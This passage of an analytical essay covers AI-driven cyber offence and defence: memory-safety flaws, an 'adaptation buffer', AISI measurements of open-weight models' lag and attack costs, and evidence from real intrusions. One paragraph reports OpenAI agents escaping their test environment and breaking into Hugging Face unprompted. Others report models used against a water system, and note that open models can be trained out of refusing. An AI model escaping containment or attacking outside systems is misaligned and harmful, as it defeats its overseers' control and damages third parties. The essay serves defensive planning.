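The flaws make a good case for replacement, however. Anthropic lists 95 public vulnerability records, and about two-thirds of them describe memory errors, which a memory-safe version would mostly rule out. Twelve records concern FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and ten of those are memory errors, so one replacement could have made ten patches unnecessary. Two others describe a memory error in open62541, which implements a protocol factory machines use to exchange data. The remaining third includes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography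 library used by billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. A proof against the right specification could have prevented that mistake, though Rust wouldn't have.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't hold back a capability for long, because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. She proposes using the buffer to make society more resilient to misuse. Glasswing and Daybreak are attempts to do this for software.

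The length of the buffer depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't monitor users or withdraw the models, and users can easily train the models to stop refusing harmful requests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far two leading Chinese open-weight models lagged behind closed models, which are available only through their makers. It compared each one with the closed models that performed about as well.

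| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the buffer is shrinking. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than a closed model seven months older, so its lag on that task is longer than the table suggests.

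If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. By the end of that period, open-source projects had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. It tested only two open models, and its evidence on longer attacks is weaker because it comes from few simulated networks. The lag could also be shorter than estimated, because AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models.

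The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that most assessments put China's models either level with the leading American ones or slightly less than a year behind. A state doesn't need to wait for a model's public release, so defenders may have less time to prepare for the most capable attackers than for criminals.

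Attackers who use open models also pay less. A full run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finishes the attack, but when runs are cheap, attackers can make up for an unreliable model by retrying. If a future model at GLM's price succeeded only once in 100 attempts, a complete takeover of such a network would cost about $4,600 on average.

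### From tests to real attacks

Skeptics point out that success on a simulated network isn't the same as a real attack, and the record of real attacks supports them. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, and attackers were known to be using one of them. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year, although the number of known flaws had risen sharply. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

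Attackers also have an adoption lag. They have to learn new tools, adapt an exploit to each target's setup and find a way to make money from it. For these reasons, the PHP attacks produced few confirmed break-ins. Criminals already earn a living from stolen passwords and old flaws, so many have little reason to change.

However, the count of exploited flaws is a poor measure of the danger. If AI lets attackers use the same 200 flaws against ten times as many targets, the count stays flat while the damage grows. The count also lags behind events. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used a flaw in VMware's server-management software since at least early September, more than two months before a fix came out.

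AI has also done much of the work in real attacks. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had its own defenses. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated, found that about 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

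According to Help Net Security, Google and its security firm Mandiant reported in November that some attackers now let AI agents run whole stages of an intrusion. At least one group no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. This is especially bad for plants that shut down only once a year, because every patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and the plant may not be able to install it for months.

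The head start is therefore the sum of three periods:

H = g + b + d,

where g is the gap between AI's first useful proofs and its first serious attacks, b is the adaptation buffer, and d is the time attackers need to put the capability to use. For a well-specified library, g is about zero. AISI's lag gives 4 to 7 months for b, and the longer estimates for China give nearly a year. The evidence on d is thin, but the first real attacks came within months, so a year is a generous allowance. That puts H between about four months and two years, and the two-year head start in the earlier examples is at the optimistic end.

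For an old controller, g is negative and still falling. AI could complete an attack on a simulated industrial network by May 2026, but by November nobody had shown that it could produce a verified replacement for an old controller. Those six months use up most or all of the buffer that AISI measured, so operators of old controllers have a head start only if attackers are slow.
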